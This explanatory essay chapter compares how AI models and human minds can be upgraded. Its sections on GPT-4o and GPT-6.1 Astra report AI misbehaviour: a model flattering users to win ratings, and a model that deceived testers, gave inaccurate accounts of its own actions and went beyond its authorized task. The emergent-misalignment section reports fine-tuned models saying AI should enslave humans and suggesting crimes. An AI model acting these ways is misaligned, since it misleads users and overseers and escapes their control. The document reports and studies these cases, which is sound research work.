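ARC Prize also tested Astra with extra tools in PRO-LONG, a harness with a protected space for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

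## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when an upgrade makes a model worse

Developers can read a change to a harness before using it, but they have to test a change to a model's weights to find out what it does. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people. OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that month, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

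Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model seeks people's approval above all else, and may exploit the quirks of whoever judges its answers instead of improving them. The updated GPT-4o complimented users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

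### How a new signal weakened an old one

The April version followed five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. For each update, OpenAI fine-tunes a pre-trained model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals that score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. In April OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

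A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so user ratings were a reasonable source of information. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has 15% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.645. If feedback has 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.69 to 0.68, although the older signals still favour the honest one. Two changes that each shift 15% of the weight to feedback could therefore look harmless separately but put the flattering answer ahead when combined.

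OpenAI's procedure was vulnerable to this kind of failure because the company tests many small adjustments independently before combining them into one model. The April update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Testing parts separately is enough only if they have little effect on each other, which is Simon's condition for near-decomposability. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account gives measurements of how much each change contributed.

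### Why the tests missed the flattery

Before release, the new version generally looked good on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But such a test relies on thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use, so it had much the same weakness as the new reward signal. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, their ratings won't show that it is a problem.

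The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model. They thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because its measurements were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when the measurements looked good.

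### Going back to the old version

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness adds to each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was in use for about five days at most.

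The rollback is the clearest case so far of the advantage that forecasters claim for digital systems. OpenAI still had the earlier model's weights and controlled the servers that ran ChatGPT, so it could return hundreds of millions of people to that version in a day. It didn't have to work out which weights in the new model produced the flattery, or train the model to stop.

But restoring the old version also removes whatever the update had improved, because nobody can subtract only the flattery from the new weights. It also doesn't undo anything people did on the model's advice during those five days. The quick rollback depended, too, on the fault being easy to see. If an update had made a model slightly worse at answering a rare medical question, OpenAI might have taken months to notice, and by then it would have made other changes.

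### Four ways to upgrade a model

The GPT-4o update was a form of fine-tuning, though much larger than the single short training run the word often suggests. Developers can also train a new model from scratch, edit individual facts in an existing one, or switch users to a different model.

| Method | Cost | Reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, and months of work | Everything the model knows and does | Loses habits or abilities that people relied on |
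| Fine-tuning | Very little for a small model and a few thousand examples, far more for a leading one | Aimed at one task or trait, but alters weights that serve others | Forgetting, or unexpected changes in behaviour |
| Direct editing of a fact | Often seconds or minutes of computing | One association, such as a person's employer | Related facts stay the same, and damage builds up over many edits |
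| Replacement | Little for the switch itself, once the new model exists | Every person and program that used the old model | The harness no longer suits the model, or users preferred the old one |

A new training run lets a developer change the model's size, design and training text all at once, but it gives the least assurance that anything from the old model will carry over. Fine-tuning keeps most of the old model and costs much less, especially if the developer trains only a small add-on set of weights.

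Direct editing comes closest to what Bostrom meant by an editable mind. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method called ROME, which treats one table of weights in a feed-forward layer as a store of facts. If *k* is the list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, the table *W* turns it into a list *Wk* that carries information about the subject. To make the table produce a different list *v*, an engineer can replace it with

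*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

Here *k*ᵀ is *k* written as a row, so the added term is a table of the same shape as *W*. The new table gives exactly *v* for the Eiffel Tower. For another subject, whose list is *m*, the output moves by the same correction multiplied by (*k* · *m*)/(*k* · *k*). If this fraction is zero, the output stays the same. If it is 0.1, perhaps because the subject is another Paris landmark, the output moves by a tenth of the correction. ROME uses a refined version of the formula that disturbs common inputs less.

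One small disturbance may do no harm, but thousands add up. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that models edited one fact after another gradually lost earlier edits and eventually general abilities. Edits also tend to be too narrow. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still recommend the Paris Métro to get there. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such implied facts in 2023 and found that editing methods often failed to update them. Corrections attached to an Engram table share this weakness.

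### Answers that an update destroys

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier learning when it learns something new. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes, and training adjusts them only to fit the current examples.

Even a network with only two weights can forget an old answer when it is trained on a new one. Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results, and both weights start at 1. For an old question with inputs (1, 1), it correctly answers 2. A new question has inputs (1, 0), and the right answer is 3. Training on the new question raises the first weight to 3 but doesn't change the second, because its input is 0. The network now answers 4 to the old question. Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, but training finds them only if the developer mixes the old question in with the new one. This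 remedy, called rehearsal, requires suitable old examples and more computing.

An average test score can hide this kind of damage, since a new correct answer cancels out a lost one. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question, before and after further training. They used 12 sets of multiple-choice questions and subtracted the changes expected from guessing. For example, a model that gets 20% of four-option questions wrong has probably guessed another 6.7% correctly. If it gets 30% wrong after the update, luck alone would switch about 2% of its answers from right to wrong.

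| Model after further training | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, trained to follow instructions | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| QwQ 32B, trained to reason at length | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| INTELLECT-2 32B, trained further on reasoning | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| OpenMath2 8B, trained heavily on mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Qwen2.5's average improved slightly, but its results in particular subjects changed much more. In mathematics, it lost 4.5% of the answers and gained 15.9%. In a small group of questions on sport and films, it lost 15.2% and gained 3.0%, so somebody who used the model to discuss films would have had good reason to call the update a failure.

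The researchers estimate that OpenMath2 lost over half of the answers its predecessor had really known. Even on the mathematics questions, it lost more than it gained. Harmon and colleagues caution that a wrong answer doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a Python program or gave a number when the test required a letter. Such a model has become worse at following instructions, which still matters to its users but may be much easier to repair than lost knowledge.

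Most widely used training procedures caused low to moderate forgetting, which is milder than the word "catastrophic" suggests, and larger models usually forgot less. After the same light training on reasoning, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 7.7% of the answers and a 32-billion-parameter one lost 3.9%. The study covered nearly 30 combinations of model and training, all with published weights, so it doesn't show how much the leading commercial models forget. Averaging the old and new weights didn't reliably prevent the losses, which fits the poor results of averaged models in the FlexOlmo experiments.

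### How flawed code led to murderous advice

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the new training examples don't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also began to tell people that AI should enslave humans and to give malicious advice about things unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

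According to The Decoder, Owain Evans, a member of the team, said such answers made up about 20% of responses to neutral, open-ended questions, while the original GPT-4o never gave them. The team used a small set of questions chosen to bring out the effect, so the rate in everyday use would probably be lower. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little of the effect.

In one control, the team paired the same requests with secure code, and the model stayed harmless. It also stayed harmless when the answers contained the same insecure code but the users had asked for it for educational purposes, so insecure code alone doesn't produce the effect. The effect seems to depend on the kind of assistant the answers portray, one that would slip a flaw into somebody's program without being asked.

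Researchers at OpenAI found strong evidence for this interpretation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects, and again found no effect when the advice was good. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of safeguards cannot fully explain it.

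The team then compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many separate patterns called features. One feature had become much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave harmful answers. Weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

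This suggests an explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including villains. Training it to give bad answers in one area can strengthen a villainous character, because such a character would give those answers. The model then acts like that character on other subjects too, which a developer who sees only the insecure code might not expect.

Later work has supported the main part of this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with published weights on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were then misaligned. After training on good advice, the rate never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240. Strengthening a single feature in a model trained on good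 advice could raise the rate to 62%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

Blocking the personas during training is a more direct test of whether they cause the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed a small group of persona-related patterns from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning, and no broad misalignment appeared. When they removed a random group of the same size instead, 27.5% of the answers were still misaligned.

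The origin of the personas is less certain. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. So the form of the examples, or the way models phrase things, must also play a part.

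It is also unclear how often this would happen by accident. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on bad advice mixed with ordinary conversations, of which only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that reduced the broad harm while teaching the narrow task equally well. Changing the mixture of examples therefore looks more promising than changing how fast the model learns from them.

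A developer who notices the problem can usually fix it with little extra training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the model repaired this way remained more likely to write insecure code. Some other bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level even after longer training.

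It is unknown whether a persona also contributed to the flattery of April 2025. OpenAI traced that problem to reward signals, and a model can learn to flatter simply because flattery scores well. In both cases, however, training for one purpose unintentionally changed other traits.

### Learning on the job

People learn new things every day, such as a colleague's name or a new route to work, without needing a new version of the brain and usually without forgetting much else. James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995 that this depends on two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the cortex absorbs them slowly as the brain replays them, partly during sleep. Mixing old and new experiences protects what the cortex already holds, much as rehearsal does in a neural network.

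People also forget as they learn. Children adopted into another country, for example, often lose nearly all of their first language. But the brain is much better at everyday learning than a language model, which ordinarily keeps the same weights however many people correct it.

The brain is at a disadvantage because nobody can test a change on a copy of it first, as Sotala imagined a digital mind doing. A student considering medical school can't send a duplicate to find out how the training would change her. People also can't go back to an earlier version of themselves. Someone who develops a fear of dogs can learn to feel safe around them, but the new learning usually suppresses the fear instead of erasing it, and the fear may return.

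When a person learns a bad lesson, it stays mostly with that person. A teacher who starts flattering her students affects one classroom, but OpenAI's mistake reached every user of GPT-4o within two days because they all used the same weights.

Continual learning systems keep learning as they work while retaining what they already know. As of late 2026, no leading AI company appears to offer a general chatbot whose weights change with each conversation. Context windows, saved notes and outside memory stores can supply new information without changing the weights.

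Narrower products have gone further in using user feedback to update their models. In September 2025 Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, said that it released new versions of its autocomplete model throughout the day and trained them on whether users accepted the suggestions. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours. Accepting a line of code is a fairly clear sign that it was useful, and a bad suggestion is easy to reject. OpenAI discovered that a thumbs-up is much harder to interpret in a conversation about something like a marriage.

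Forgetting also remains an obstacle. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training examples from a new passage and trains on them. It learned new facts well, but its answers about earlier passages got worse as the updates accumulated.

Even if researchers overcome forgetting, continual learning would give AI some of the drawbacks of a brain. Rollback would become less useful, because a model that had learned from a customer for six months would lose what it had learned if its developer restored the original file. Daily copies would help only if somebody knew on which day the model had gone wrong. If each customer's model learned separately, a developer would also have millions of versions to test instead of one.

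### Upgrades that users or developers refuse

An upgrade only helps if users accept it. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most tests, but many users protested when OpenAI released it in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some found the older model warmer, and others had built their routines around it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

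This dispute makes it harder to say what counts as an upgrade. OpenAI had withdrawn the April version of GPT-4o because it was too agreeable, yet some people missed the warmth that remained in the version it restored. User ratings can't show whether these people were right about their own needs or preferred something that wasn't good for them.

Developers may also decide not to release an upgrade. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking first.

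The problem seems to have come with an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. An agent that keeps going is more useful, but it may keep going when it should stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that work on safety and alignment always involves a trade-off.

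Outsiders can't easily check how serious the faults were. Most of the details come from a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests that the *Wall Street Journal* didn't identify. Still, OpenAI kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release.

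Stopping the model before release spared users its faults but also denied them its improvements. The delay to the series was short, and by November outside testers were already reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

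## Upgrading people: implants, embryo selection and tools

OpenAI can replace its models with newer versions, but nobody can do the same with a person's brain. Surgeons can, however, put electrodes in it, parents can choose among embryos, and people can learn to read or use a computer. How far people can improve in these ways matters as much to the comparison with AI as what engineers can do to a model.

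### How an implant reads and stimulates the brain

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which an electrode can detect from about a tenth of a millimetre away. A program called a decoder learns which patterns of spikes go with which intended movements. According to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, Elon Musk's company Neuralink uses a surgical robot to insert 64 flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the decoder moves a cursor.

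Electrodes can also send signals into the brain. A small current makes nearby neurons fire regardless of their function. The human cortex has roughly 16 million neurons for each electrode in a Neuralink implant.

Keeping the electrodes working has been difficult. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* also reports that only 10 to 15% were working in the company's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, whose threads had pulled back from the brain. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company then changed its procedure and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants.

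### What patients can do with implants

Converting implant results to bits per second makes them easier to compare. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) counts English text at about one bit per character, because the preceding letters make the next one fairly predictable. A typist who types 120 five-letter words a minute therefore conveys 10 bits a second.

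| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate implant, attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink implant, imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Neuralink implant, attempted speech | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narrator | 160 | 13 |

The implant figures are the best results from individual participants. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes the latest trial by BrainGate, an academic project. Both participants used the device at home, after calibrating it with as few as 30 sentences. The faster participant got 1.6% of words wrong. That person had a spinal cord injury but could still talk, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and so already had a quicker way to communicate.

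Neuralink's speech result, from October 2026, is preliminary and comes from one participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) gives an error rate of 5.8% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A team in San Francisco had reached 78 words a minute in 2023, but with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and an error rate of 25%. Progress since then has therefore been mostly in accuracy and vocabulary. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, a conversational speed, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

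Cursor control is nominally faster. In October, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second and claimed that this beats most able-bodied people, in a post that the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026) reproduces. The score depends on the number of targets and how many correct choices the user makes. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct choice is worth nearly 10 bits, so the record would be little more than one correct choice a second.

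Neuralink puts ordinary mouse users at 8 to 10 bits a second, but *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured only 4.8 to 6.4 in a different task. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns against ranking these figures directly, because laboratories use different tasks and formulas. The best participant in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second. As a rough guide to the pace, rising from there to 11.32 in nine years means doubling about every five and a half years, while the record for data center capacity doubles every seven months.

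Neuralink set its record by improving the decoder, which it trained on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants. Six participants set personal bests. Some now needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day, and in one experiment a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier still worked. People who already had the implant got these improvements without another operation, much as ChatGPT's users get a new model, but the improvements were to a program outside the brain.

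Implanted hardware is harder to replace. Zheng and Meister describe patients who remained legally blind after receiving implants meant to restore their sight. The main manufacturers have since gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned devices in their eyes.

No implant appears to have raised the general mental ability of a healthy person. The Neuralink and BrainGate trials enrol people with paralysis or other serious conditions, and sending commands out of the brain faster doesn't improve its memory or reasoning. In November 2026 Neuralink said that US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the large study that normally precedes an application to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

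### The memory prosthesis

The closest thing to a mental upgrade comes from a 2018 study in which Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that stimulating the hippocampus improved memory in a small group of epilepsy patients. The patients already had electrodes there because doctors were looking for the source of their seizures.

Signals in the hippocampus pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The team recorded both while each patient looked at an image and, after a short delay, picked it out from several others. They used the recordings to build a mathematical model that predicted CA1's firing from CA3's when the patient remembered correctly. In later trials, they stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at a new image. Ordinary deep brain stimulation instead repeats a fixed pattern whatever the brain is doing, according to *Evolving Applications, Technological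 Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*.

Short-term memory improved by 37% over baseline. In a second test, patients were asked to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and they did 35% better on those shown with stimulation. These are large effects, but the trial was small and tested only memory for images over little more than an hour.

Later experiments suggest that the method mainly repairs weak memories. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, people with a history of head injury benefited more than those without one. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) tested fixed patterns meant to strengthen memory for particular kinds of image, such as animals. Performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and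 category. Improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one, and nearly all of them were in patients with poor memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

A review from May 2026, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls memory prostheses largely exploratory, partly because researchers don't fully understand how human memory works. A rat experiment offers one hint that memories might have a transferable form. According to *Delaying memory decline*, researchers recorded firing patterns from trained rats in 2013 and used them to stimulate untrained rats, whose working memory improved. This is still far from copying a skill. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that a pattern copied from a pianist's cortex would also have to suit the recipient's hands, muscle control, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice but could not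 easily replace it.

### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as intelligence. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of two embryos would gain about 4 IQ points over a random choice, and choosing the best of a thousand about 24.

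They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That is what one would expect if the predictor explained half of the variation in IQ. A general formula for the gain is

gain = *e*(*n*) × 15 × √(*r*²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and *r*² is the share of the variation that the predictor explains. The formula halves this share because siblings differ less than unrelated people. *e*(*n*) is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos is above the average, and it rises only from 0.56 for two embryos to 3.24 for a thousand.

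| Embryos | Predictor explains 50% | Predictor explains 10% | Predictor explains 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 10.9 | 7.7 |

No existing predictor comes close to explaining half of the variation in intelligence. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that, with the predictors then available, the best-scoring embryo would average only about 2.5 IQ points above its siblings. Scores also predict intelligence less well within families than between them, because some of the genetic variants are correlated with better schooling or richer parents but do not cause higher intelligence.

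In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that a US company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising a gain of more than six points from ten embryos. By the formula above, this would require a predictor that explains about 14% of the variation within its limits of use. The claim comes from a company that sells the service.

A thousand embryos is also far more than IVF can produce, since one round often yields fewer than ten usable ones. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, and a similar method might one day supply human embryos in large numbers. Shulman and Bostrom thought it could even allow several generations of selection in a laboratory before anyone was born. They estimated that choosing one embryo in ten for five generations could raise IQ by up to 65 points. This assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them.

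Embryo selection can also have side effects because genes, like the weights of a neural network, are not neatly modular. Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in 2021 that many variants influence several traits, so selecting for one trait can raise the risk of an unwanted one.

Even a perfect method of embryo selection would work slowly. A child born in 2027 would be 25 in 2052, and selection would do nothing for people already alive. If parents used it for a tenth of all births and each selected child gained five points, the average for that year's children would rise by half a point. The effect on a country's best scientists might be greater, because a small shift in a bell curve changes its extremes most, but they would still need decades to grow up and train.

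### Reading as an upgrade to the visual system

Learning changes an existing brain without surgery or waiting for a new generation. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children. In better readers, written words produced a stronger response in a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere. Written sentences also activated much of the network that handles speech, so learning to read had allowed people to take in language by sight as well as by hearing.

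Most of the changes appeared in people who had learned to read as adults, which shows that the adult brain can still be upgraded in this way. The same patch responded a little less to faces in good readers, which suggested that reading had taken over some of the space. But a 2019 study in India by Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues found no such loss, so learning to read may not weaken existing abilities the way new training can in a neural network.

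Reading lets people take in words about 50% faster than listening to a narrator (roughly 240 a minute against 160) and learn from authors they will never meet. But it takes years of practice, and every child has to start from scratch, whereas a company that has trained one AI model to read can copy that model instead of training another.

### Notebooks, computers and the extended mind

Tools can raise what people achieve without changing their brains. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further, arguing that some tools are literally part of the mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up its address in the notebook, while a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. They argued that if Otto always has the notebook with him and trusts it automatically,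 it does the same job as Inga's memory and should also be called memory.

They also used *Tetris*, in which players fit falling shapes together. Mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second. Rotating it on screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, so good players let the computer do it.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that a tool can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it, and that notebooks lack many features of human memory. Otto's notes don't fade, for example, and a similar event doesn't bring them to mind. The comparison with AI doesn't depend on who is right. If a model's harness counts towards what an AI system can do, then Otto's notebook should count towards what Otto can do. A person with a computer is then partly upgradable, since they can buy a faster one or restore last week's files.

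### Organizations as a way to add minds

People can exceed the limits of one brain by working together in organizations. In 2015, two teams at the CERN laboratory published a measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in a paper with 5,154 authors. No single person could have built the detectors, written the software and analysed the data.

In a limited sense, an organization has all three properties claimed for AI. It can hire more people, reorganize one department while the others carry on, and replace a manager or reverse a bad policy. Sotala describes technology and social organization as a form of self-improvement that people have long practised, though it has left the core of the brain unchanged.

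Communication limits the gains from adding people, much as wiring limits the gains from a larger brain. A group of 100 contains 4,950 pairs of people who might need to talk. Companies reduce the number of conversations needed by dividing people into departments that deal with each other mainly through managers, which makes the company nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. However, information gets lost as it passes between departments. As with teams of AI agents, extra members help most when the work is easy to divide.

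These resources make it misleading to compare one unaided brain with a gigawatt data center. The people who built New Carlisle also had computers and worked in large companies. A fairer test would compare a team of people using AI with an AI system working alone, with the same task, budget and tools for both. Any advantage the AI system showed would then come from not having people in the process.

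### Ten bits a second

One reply is that better tools don't close the gap with AI, because the link between person and machine stays slow and the person's own capacity stays fixed. Musk treats the slow link as an engineering problem. In October 2026 he promised that Neuralink's output would vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing "in a few years".

Zheng and Meister's evidence suggests that a faster link between brain and computer would not help much. They estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits a second across many kinds of tasks, and that slow fingers are not the reason. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder took about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, or 11.8 bits a second, before starting to solve it. Another memorised the order of 52 cards at 17.7 bits a second.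 Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone can already handle.

The exact figure depends on the method. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects, and it gives 13 for listening to English but 39 for speech in 17 languages. *The restless brain* separately estimates conscious awareness at 100 bits a second or less. "Tens of bits" is safer than "ten", but even 100 is a tiny fraction of the 1.6 billion bits a second that Zheng and Meister calculate for the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye.

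In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle defends faster implants, which his company Paradromics makes. He accepts that behaviour runs at under 50 bits a second but argues that experience needs much more. Someone who throws a ball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog makes a one-bit decision each time, but seeing, aiming and throwing involve far more information. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost their sight or movement, though it doesn't show that implants would help anyone think faster.

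Paradromics reports more than 200 bits a second in benchmark tests of its implant hardware, but this measures how much information the device can collect, not how fast a user can decide what to say. Jiang expects users' decisions to become the bottleneck as devices improve. He also notes that all existing measurements involve natural bodies and ordinary tasks, so people might form plans faster than those measurements show. An implant that let somebody converse at several hundred words a minute would be evidence for this, but none has yet matched ordinary speech.

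The second part of the reply, that the person's own capacity stays fixed, is therefore stronger. At 10 bits a second, someone who never slept would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits in 100 years, or less than 4 gigabytes. Llama 4 Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens of training text contain nearly 4,000 times as much, assuming four characters per token and one bit per character. People evidently learn far more from each bit, but they can't add hardware to make up for a shortage of time.

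How much bandwidth a person needs depends on what they have to do. Setting a goal needs very little. A 20-word request contains about 100 bits and takes ten seconds to type, but it can start a search through millions of documents. Checking the work needs much more bandwidth, because a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 4,500 words a minute, nearly 19 times as fast as a person reads. If somebody has to read every line, the model is idle most of the time. Automatic tests and summaries reduce the reading, but then the person relies on software to select what to check.

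Experiments also show that adding a person doesn't always help. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, often because people couldn't tell when to trust it. The studies predate today's models and mostly involved short decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, so they are weak evidence about teams that work with AI for months.

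## What forecasters infer from these advantages

AI that could work without people would matter most in AI research, where each improvement could help produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned this prediction into an explicit argument, so critics could point to the premise they rejected.

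### Chalmers's argument from extendible methods

Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. His argument has three premises:

- If people create AI that matches human intelligence, they will do it by an extendible method.
- They will soon be able to extend that method.
- Extending it will produce AI with greater than human intelligence.

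Having children isn't an extendible method, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Chalmers thought copying a brain in software might not be one either, because engineers could copy every connection without learning how to improve the design.

Scalability supports the premise that the method will be extendible. If a developer reaches human-level AI by training a large network, the obvious next step is to train a larger one. Modularity makes it more likely that people can extend the method soon, since they can improve the training program, the training text or the harness without redesigning the rest. Upgradability bears on the last premise, because a developer whose upgrade fails, as an upgrade to GPT-4o did, can go back to the old version and try again.

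This support is incomplete, because a method that is extendible in principle may be slow to extend in practice. If a company needs most of the world's chips to reach human-level AI, for example, it might wait years for enough chips to extend its method. This doesn't undermine Chalmers's argument, because by "soon" he means within decades. A forecaster who expects the extension to take months needs a further argument.

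Chalmers's argument that slightly superhuman AI would lead to AI far beyond any person assumes that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing their successors. Otherwise, the gains could shrink with each generation. If they were 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would be only about 21%.

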